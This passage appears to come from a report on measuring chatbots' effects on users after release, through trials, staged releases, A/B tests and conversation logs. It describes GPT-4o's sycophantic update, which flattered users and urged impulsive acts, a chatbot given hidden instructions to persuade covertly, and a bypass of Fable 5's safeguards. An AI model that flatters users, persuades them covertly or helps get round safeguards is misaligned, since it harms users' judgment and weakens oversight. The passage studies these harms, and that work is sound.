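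People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may have done harm, or the political ones may have done good. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse and the political group was better, which favours the second explanation, but this comparison was not randomised. Everyone in the randomised groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial is much stronger evidence that extra friendliness has no health benefit than that chatbots in general have none.

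These results suggest a problem with training models on people's immediate reactions, because ratings of single conversations will overstate how much people will like a friendly model a month later. OpenAI partly blamed this kind of training when a 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered its users.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Kirk and colleagues decided how often people talked to the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another large trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and let them use it more if they chose. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109. They measured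 loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between voice and text and between topics. The revised version, from October, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. These associations were small, and the experiment can't show what caused them because the researchers didn't assign the extra time. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might use chatbots more, or something else, such as a break-up, might cause both.

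Average loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the study had no control group without the chatbot, so the fall could reflect a trend in the wider population. It would be wrong to cite the study as proof that ChatGPT reduces loneliness or that heavy use causes it.

The experiment that blocked people's AI assistants partly tests whether heavy daily use causes loneliness. If it does, loneliness should have fallen most among heavy users during the block. Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between how much time people had spent with AI each day and how much their loneliness fell. Loneliness did fall more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Perhaps AI had become a bigger part of their routines, but early adopters may also differ from other users in ways that could explain the result.

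The same experiment is the best evidence that using AI displaces contact with other people. The gap between the two groups' daily numbers of social interactions widened during the two weeks, so a shorter block would have shown a smaller effect. Two weeks after the block ended, people who had gone without AI for the full period were still less lonely. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they had not when the block ended. This follow-up is weaker evidence than the main result because it reached 76% of the two-week group but only 66% of the control group. If people who had a bad experience were less likely to reply, the uneven response could have created some of the difference.

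### A control group that played word games

Researchers can find out what a companion chatbot adds by comparing it with another way of spending the same time. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. They used screenshots to check that participants did this, and 155 people finished.

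The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika group did report a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46) and after two weeks, but not after three. A one-week trial would have shown this effect but not that it faded. It is also unclear whether the effect was good or bad, since wanting company could lead someone to call a friend or could mean that they feel alone.

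Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who replied had used the app again, while 62% of the other group had carried on with the word games. This is some evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. But researchers paid these participants to try one, and people who seek out a companion app may be more likely to form a habit.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger and more positive effects on their social lives, but seeing it as humanlike was unrelated to their scores on a separate scale of social health. They may have been wrong that the chatbot helped them, or the scale may have missed the benefit. A developer that only asked users whether a product had helped them could not tell which explanation was correct.

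A trial can compare chatbots both with each other and with no AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned people to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no AI, and had the chatbot users talk to it every other day for three weeks. This design can show whether a neutral chatbot is better than none and whether sycophancy makes it worse. The paper's title gives its main finding.

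### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Many worries about chatbots assume that small effects add up over time. For political persuasion, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They built a chatbot service with features similar to ChatGPT's, and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

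- **Covert persuasion.** The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- **Open persuasion.** The person used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.
- **Control.** The person used the ordinary chatbot and finished with a conversation about autumn.

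The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

One reason is that people rarely saw the arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had tried to create more openings. Five weeks in, when only a third of the group had seen any mention, they added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen.

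The mentions were also short. The sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical conversation that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose chatbot argued for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against it had 1.8. The covert group therefore saw roughly 100 to 160 such words on average in eight weeks, fewer than the open group saw in one sitting.

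Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would have for persuasion. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded, so the number of mentions doesn't fully explain the results. Even among people the arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

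The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as it was overall, though the researchers chose this group after seeing the data. An earlier part of the study also suggests that persuasion fades. People paid to discuss social media with a chatbot biased in its favour shifted by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the shift had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later.

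The manipulation experiments at Google DeepMind did not establish how often persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use. That frequency can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. If one in a thousand users has a conversation that moves their opinion by 21 points, and the other users' opinions don't change, the average effect across all users is 0.021 points.

Covert persuasion could also lose the company users, because people in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. It could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of only instructing it, which this experiment didn't test. Persuasion might have less effect on issues about which people already have firm views.

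### What the comparisons can detect

| Trial | Length | People | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | Colder versions of the same model |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 | Other topics, and text or voice |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 183 | Word games |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 625 | One day without AI |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | 3,160 | The same chatbot without persuasion |

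The right control group depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. If a developer is replacing one chatbot with another, most users would otherwise have the old one, so comparing the new chatbot with the old is more useful than comparing it with nothing. A company launching its first companion app for lonely people needs to know what they would do without it, so a control group without AI is more relevant.

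The Replika trial found no effect, which is good evidence against large average effects over three weeks but doesn't conflict with the findings of small effects elsewhere. With 78 people using Replika and 77 playing games, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The fall in loneliness when people gave up AI was about 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small with the same comparison would have required about 1,570 people in each group. Measuring each person repeatedly, as Zhao and colleagues did, reduces the number of people needed.

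Evidence about vulnerable users is even thinner. Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of the Replika users as vulnerable, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures. This group reported no greater social effects than the other 47, but with so few people the study could have missed even a fairly large difference. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population and say harm to vulnerable users remains possible. The people at greatest risk also tend to be missing from trials, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for four weeks of surveys, and researchers have good ethical reasons not to give them a chatbot that might make things worse.

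### Years, rare harms and other people

Following people for years is difficult because they drop out. Kirk and colleagues lost about 9% of participants in four weeks, which is low, but a trial that kept losing people at that rate would have only about 30% left after a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of people who used the companion service Character.AI, surveyed 1,182 people and got answers from 439 of them (37%) about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, but the people who dropped out may have fared better or worse than those who stayed. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which works only if their model of who drops out is right.

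These trials are also too small to detect rare, severe harms. People in the four-week friendliness trial could press a button to report harm, but they used it only for technical problems. By the rule of three, no reports of harm from 1,996 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, or 150,000 people among 100 million users. If a chatbot raised the monthly rate of some psychiatric emergency from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

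These trials also measure only the people who take part. When participants without AI asked a colleague for help, nobody recorded whether the colleague enjoyed the contact or lost half an hour's work. Researchers could study such effects by randomly assigning whole offices or schools instead of individuals, but they would need a large number of groups, and effects on politics or the job market would still reach people outside them.

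Mitchell and colleagues propose closing some of these gaps by combining trials, records of ordinary use, and simulated users. Trials can isolate causes, but they are short, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Records cover natural use over long periods but don't show what caused a change. Simulations can explore dangerous situations safely but tend to become unrealistic over long periods. Mitchell and colleagues call in particular for measures of how users change, datasets that follow the same people over many sessions, and training methods that take long-term effects into account.

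Researchers could estimate someone's loneliness or dependence from what they write to the chatbot, instead of sending them a questionnaire every week. This would let researchers follow far more people for far longer, and look for points at which a user starts to get worse quickly. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates need careful validation, since someone who never mentions being depressed may still be depressed, and many of the questionnaires they are based on have a Western bias. A sensible first step would be to use both the estimates and questionnaires in a trial and see whether they agree.

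Companies hold most of the datasets. Users can donate their own chat histories to researchers, but donors may be unrepresentative, and a year of someone's conversations can reveal far more than they expected when they agreed to share them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking for consent repeatedly during a study, not only at the start.

The proposal for training is the riskiest. Developers would reward a model when its users seem to be doing better over time, which would counter the bias towards whatever pleases people immediately. However, if the reward depends on what users write, a model could earn it by steering them away from talking about their problems. Developers would need to check regularly whether users were actually better off, using evidence that the model can't influence so easily.

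## Evidence from limited releases and A/B tests

A limited release can reach far more people than a trial, and its users use the model for their own purposes. Before each step of a staged release, the developer has to decide who gets access, what to measure, and what result would stop the next step.

Expanding a release in smaller steps limits the harm that could follow from a risk earlier steps missed. Suppose 10,000 people use a new model for a month and none of them comes to serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the developer then admits 100,000 people, it should expect at most about 30 serious cases at that step. If it goes straight to 500 million, it could expect up to 150,000. If each step is ten times larger than the last and no serious harm appears, the upper bound on the rate falls tenfold each time, so the limit stays at about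 30 expected cases per step. This works only if the harm appears during the step, somebody reports it, and later users resemble earlier ones. The last condition often fails, because early users tend to be enthusiasts or professionals.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

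*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI learned between its staged releases of GPT-2. The company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found few explicit plans for misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

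Four outside institutions also studied the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge fake news stories written by GPT-2. When the stories were hand-picked, people found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A second study without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This was useful evidence for the last stage of the release because it suggested that the full model would add little to the risk from the version already in circulation.

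A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writings from different extremist ideologies, and the model produced text consistent with each one. The extra training made the output harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI built its own detector, which was about 95% accurate at telling the full model's output from human writing. But if GPT-2 wrote only one in 100 posts on a forum, and the detector was 95% accurate on both kinds of text, about 84% of the posts it flagged would have been written by people.

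Solaiman and colleagues also found that programmers were using GPT-2 to complete code and that others were using it to correct grammar and write poetry. They took this variety of uses as a sign that larger versions would be useful too, but they did not measure how much users benefited.

OpenAI acknowledged an obvious gap in the evidence about misuse. Governments and skilled criminals don't discuss their plans on public forums, so finding no such plans there is weak evidence that they have none. OpenAI also said that examples of misuse would affect the timing of later releases, but did not specify how many or how serious the examples would have to be. Students at two universities had already replicated GPT-2, and one group had published a similar model, so by the end of the staged release OpenAI could no longer prevent much by withholding its own.

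Each stage also tested a weaker model than the next stage did. Using the results to predict the next model's behaviour is reasonable if a larger model does the same things somewhat better, but Ganguli and colleagues later argued that some abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow.

### The update that people liked

Unlike GPT-2, which people could download, ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update in April 2025 went wrong.

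OpenAI combined several changes in one model, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

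The new model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its results on static tests were generally good, but none of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions among real users, and the small number of people who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against the good test results and decided to launch.

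OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

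The way OpenAI combined the changes may explain why the model became sycophantic, but it doesn't explain why the A/B test missed this, since the test used the combined model. The test measured whether people liked the model's replies at the time, and they did like them, including the sycophancy that made them harmful. A test with a hundred times as many users would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a measure of success, so the company was partly judging the model by the same feedback it had trained the model to get.

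In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users tire of, as they partly did in the four-week friendliness trial. But it won't help when a user is still pleased a year later that the chatbot supported a bad decision.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let interested users try some models early, and to block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results look good. Giving testers more influence seems right after this episode, but it's hard to say how much, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one was very weak evidence of a problem.

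### What an A/B test can miss

Online companies ran A/B tests long before they ran chatbots. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities had learned from these tests. The tests typically last three days to three months, but the companies mostly care about results over a quarter or a year.

This short horizon causes fewer wrong decisions than one might expect. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. These results are reassuring, but two months is not very long, and agreement would also be high if most changes made no difference at either point.

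The exceptions are more relevant to chatbots, and most of those the specialists described involved content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and similar material. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the reverse and showed fewer videos it classed as trashy. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but within three months they were watching more than the comparison group. Flattery from a chatbot may well work like clickbait, in which case a two-week test would favour the version that does worse in the long run.

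A short test can badly underestimate the size of an effect, even when the effect keeps the same direction. Sigerson and colleagues report that changes to what a social media site shows can take about a month to produce half their eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final level along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test would pick up only 28% of it.

Companies sometimes try to predict a long-term result from several short-term ones, using a formula called a surrogate index. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which analyses the Netflix tests, argues that the benefit of running more tests can outweigh the greater reliability of waiting for long-term results. That is sensible when choosing between two layouts for a film menu, but the method assumes that the short-term measures capture every route by which a change affects the long-term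 outcome. If a chatbot gradually makes people worse at judging their own ideas without affecting how they use it in the first two weeks, the index will miss the harm.

A second limit is that a test can't reveal a harm that none of its chosen metrics measure. Developers choose the metrics beforehand for a good reason, since a developer who looks at fifty metrics afterwards can nearly always find one that improved. But the long-term outcomes that companies track are mostly commercial, such as the number of daily users. If a chatbot made people dependent on it, a company that tested daily use over two years would count this as a success.

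A metric can also stop being a good measure once people try to raise it. One specialist gave the example of a company that finds that users who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, more users will return on day 7, but returning will no longer be a good sign that they will stay. The thumbs-up button may have had the same problem, since it was probably a better measure of a good reply before OpenAI trained the model to get more clicks on it.

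The third limit is spillover, which occurs when one group's version affects the other group. Suppose a new chatbot would raise demand for medical scans by 10% if everyone used it, making waiting times longer. In a test on 1% of users, demand rises by only 0.1%, which is too little to lengthen the wait noticeably. Any delay also falls on both groups equally, so comparing them shows no difference in waiting times. The test could correctly measure the extra scans and still miss the harm to people waiting for one.

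Spillover can also happen through training. Sigerson and colleagues point out that some systems keep learning from both groups' data during a test. If a company trained one model on feedback from everyone, users of the old version would help shape the new one, and the difference between the groups would no longer measure the effect of a full release.

A short test also includes too many heavy users. Someone who opens a chatbot every day is certain to appear in a one-week test, while someone who opens it on one random day a month has about a 23% chance. If occasional users are more easily misled, or benefit more from help, the test's average won't match the average for the whole population.

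### How many users a test needs

Rare harms require very large tests. For an outcome that a developer either does or doesn't observe in each user, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who have the outcome with the old version and p₂ is the share with the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the earlier example of a psychiatric emergency whose rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, p₁ is 0.00001 and p₂ is 0.00002:

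n = 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million

The developer would then expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. It needs that many cases because chance alone can easily move such counts by five or ten.

| Usual rate of the outcome | Users per group to detect a doubling | Users per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 1.6 million |
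| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 16 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 165 million |

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could have found 4.8 million people for a test. Measuring the outcome would have been harder, since a chatbot company records clicks and messages but doesn't normally know who went to hospital. The test also raises an ethical problem, because in this example about 24 extra people come to harm during it. That is far fewer than the 5,000 extra cases if the company released the model to all 500 million users without noticing the harm, but a developer who already suspects the harm should try to fix it before testing.

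The same formula applies to benefits. If a chatbot prompts a few people in every 100,000 to see a doctor in time, an A/B test of ordinary size will miss that as well.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It considered the model too dangerous for the public, so it used a staged release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first stage, in which the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before a general release, and planned to try them first on a less risky model.

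The first stage produced a lot of evidence about benefits. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

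The repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it. A laboratory test would have counted the flaws the model found, but it took a limited release to show that repair was now the bottleneck.

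The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and many of the patches were not yet due. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the main figure. The best comparison with an older model comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it fixed in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time.

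This stage could provide little evidence about misuse, because Anthropic had picked defenders as the users. On 22 May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It then announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get access. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the move from limited to general release had taken less than three months.

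Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for selected organisations. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. This is fairly strong evidence for the safeguards, but the announcements of the earlier stages had given no measurable threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met one.

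The classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. If the figure was close to 5% and one session in 10,000 was malicious, at least 499 of every 500 interruptions would affect a harmless user. A single interruption is a minor inconvenience because the user still gets an answer from a good model, but a biologist who is interrupted all day loses much of the benefit. Anthropic can count these interruptions immediately, but not the attacks they prevented.

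The general release of Claude Fable 5 quickly brought new information. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that one day after launch, Anthropic reversed a hidden limit on using the model for AI research after researchers and developers complained. Hidden limits make the evidence from a release unreliable, because users may blame the model for failures the company caused on purpose.

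Two days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model.

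Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a test of how much the bypass had added to what other models could already do. Several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model tested could match the one demonstration of exploiting one. This is the right comparison for estimating a counterfactual effect, but Anthropic ran it while trying to get its product back on the market, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. The company restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

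Anthropic has since made some of these stages permanent. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay also describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes. The pause and the delay produce evidence only if somebody uses the time to gather it, for example by testing the new safeguards or following users of the models already available.

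### Taking a model back

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model itself. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. It also sees much less of what people do with them, so OpenAI had to watch forums to learn how people were using GPT-2. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the classifiers that a hosted service would run alongside it. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence before publishing weights than before widening access to a hosted service by one step.

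Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee control for long, as the students who replicated GPT-2 showed. Being able to withdraw a model limits harm, but also makes its benefits less dependable. After the Fable suspension, ServeTheHome, a website about computer servers, warned that sudden loss of access can badly disrupt businesses that rely on one model. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't face that risk.

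Restoring an old model does not undo the new one's effects on its users. Suppose a woman showed GPT-4o her business plan on Saturday, got lavish praise and resigned from her job on Monday morning. OpenAI's rollback that day would not get her job back. She might not even hear about it, or connect it with the praise she had received.

OpenAI could have estimated how common such cases were by surveying the people in its A/B test a few months later, since the test had given the new model to a randomly chosen group before everyone else. The control group also later had the model for a few days, which would have made any difference between the groups smaller, and the test may have been too small to detect rare harms. Still, the survey could have found out whether people had acted on the model's advice and whether they regretted it. Neither of OpenAI's statements mentions any follow-up of the people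 who used the model.

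## What records of real use show

A company that runs a chatbot stores its users' conversations, so it has evidence of how people use the chatbot after release. However, there are far too many conversations for people to read, and many contain things that users would not want a stranger to see.

### How to study conversations without reading them

Companies now use language models to read records of real use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential system from Anthropic that does this in five steps.

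1. **Sample.** Clio takes a random sample of conversations.
2. **Extract.** A model notes the topic, language and other features of each conversation, leaving out private details.
3. **Group.** A program puts similar conversations together and drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. **Describe.** A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
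5. **Check.** Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see only the remaining summaries, but they can still find patterns they hadn't thought to look for. For example, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Such misuse can be invisible in any single conversation. A run on 100,000 conversations costs only about $49.

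The team tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations often wander between topics, so its accuracy on them may be lower. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the final summaries contained no private information. However, Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from its summaries.

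If analysts already know what they want to count, they can skip the grouping and have a model sort each message into fixed categories.

### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a large study by OpenAI and academic economists, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed identifying details, and a model then classified each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The sample excluded business accounts, people who had opted out of sharing their data for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations. The study therefore provides no evidence about children, and it could miss some of the most sensitive conversations if people tend to delete them.

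About 77% of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2%, programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. An earlier analysis of online posts had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. The logs are better evidence, because people who post about their chatbot are not typical users. Even so, users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection comes to roughly 50 million a day.

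For a release decision, these figures help to estimate f(c), the share of conversations in which each situation arises. The shares can change quickly. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

Average behaviour can change even if individuals' behaviour doesn't. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individuals' habits changed very little. The user population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Chatterji and colleagues instead found that most of the fall in the share of ChatGPT messages about work occurred within groups of users who had joined at the same time.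 This may be because the two products differ. But a group's share of work messages can also fall without any member's share changing, if some members leave and others start to send more messages.

Logs provide weaker evidence of benefits. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. By July 2025, interactions rated good were more than four times as common as those rated bad. The ratio was over 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk, relationships and role play, but only 2.7 for technical help. Users find out immediately when a spreadsheet formula fails but may not find out for years that advice about a marriage was bad, so these ratios don't show that ChatGPT is better at helping with relationships than with spreadsheets.

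Hicke and Tomlinson tried a more direct measure, which was whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on only 62% of them. Many conversations that a model labelled incomplete had no clear task, such as those in which the user wrote only "Hi".

### From a percentage to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages convert to the following numbers of people.

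| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together. They also can't be converted into yearly totals. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same 1.2 million people talked about suicide every week, but about 62 million if they were different people each week.

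These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Any group of 800 million people will include many who have suicidal thoughts, with or without chatbots. Suppose that 0.3% of users are planning suicide in a given week and that half of them mention it to ChatGPT. The logs would then show 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, even if the chatbot made no difference to any of them. The figure would still be 0.15% if the chatbot made things worse for one in 100 of these people, which is 12,000, or if it left the same number better off by persuading them to get help.

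To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what happened after the conversation, but the log ends when the user stops replying. The user may have called a friend, fallen asleep or come to harm. Benefits are hard to confirm for the same reason. If ChatGPT gives a user the number of a crisis line, the log shows the number but not whether the user called it.

The estimates are still useful to a developer because they show that these conversations are common enough to need careful testing, and they can reveal whether the model's replies are improving. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. However, it didn't give the original rates, so outsiders can't work out how many bad replies remained. What counts as a bad reply is also uncertain,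 as clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71–77% of the time.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Counting rare conversations is difficult even with an accurate classifier. Suppose 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag:

- 1,350 of the 1,500 people who show the signs
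- 9,985 of the 998,500 people who don't

About 88% of the flags would be false, and 1.13% of users would be flagged, more than seven times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where it compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease.

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

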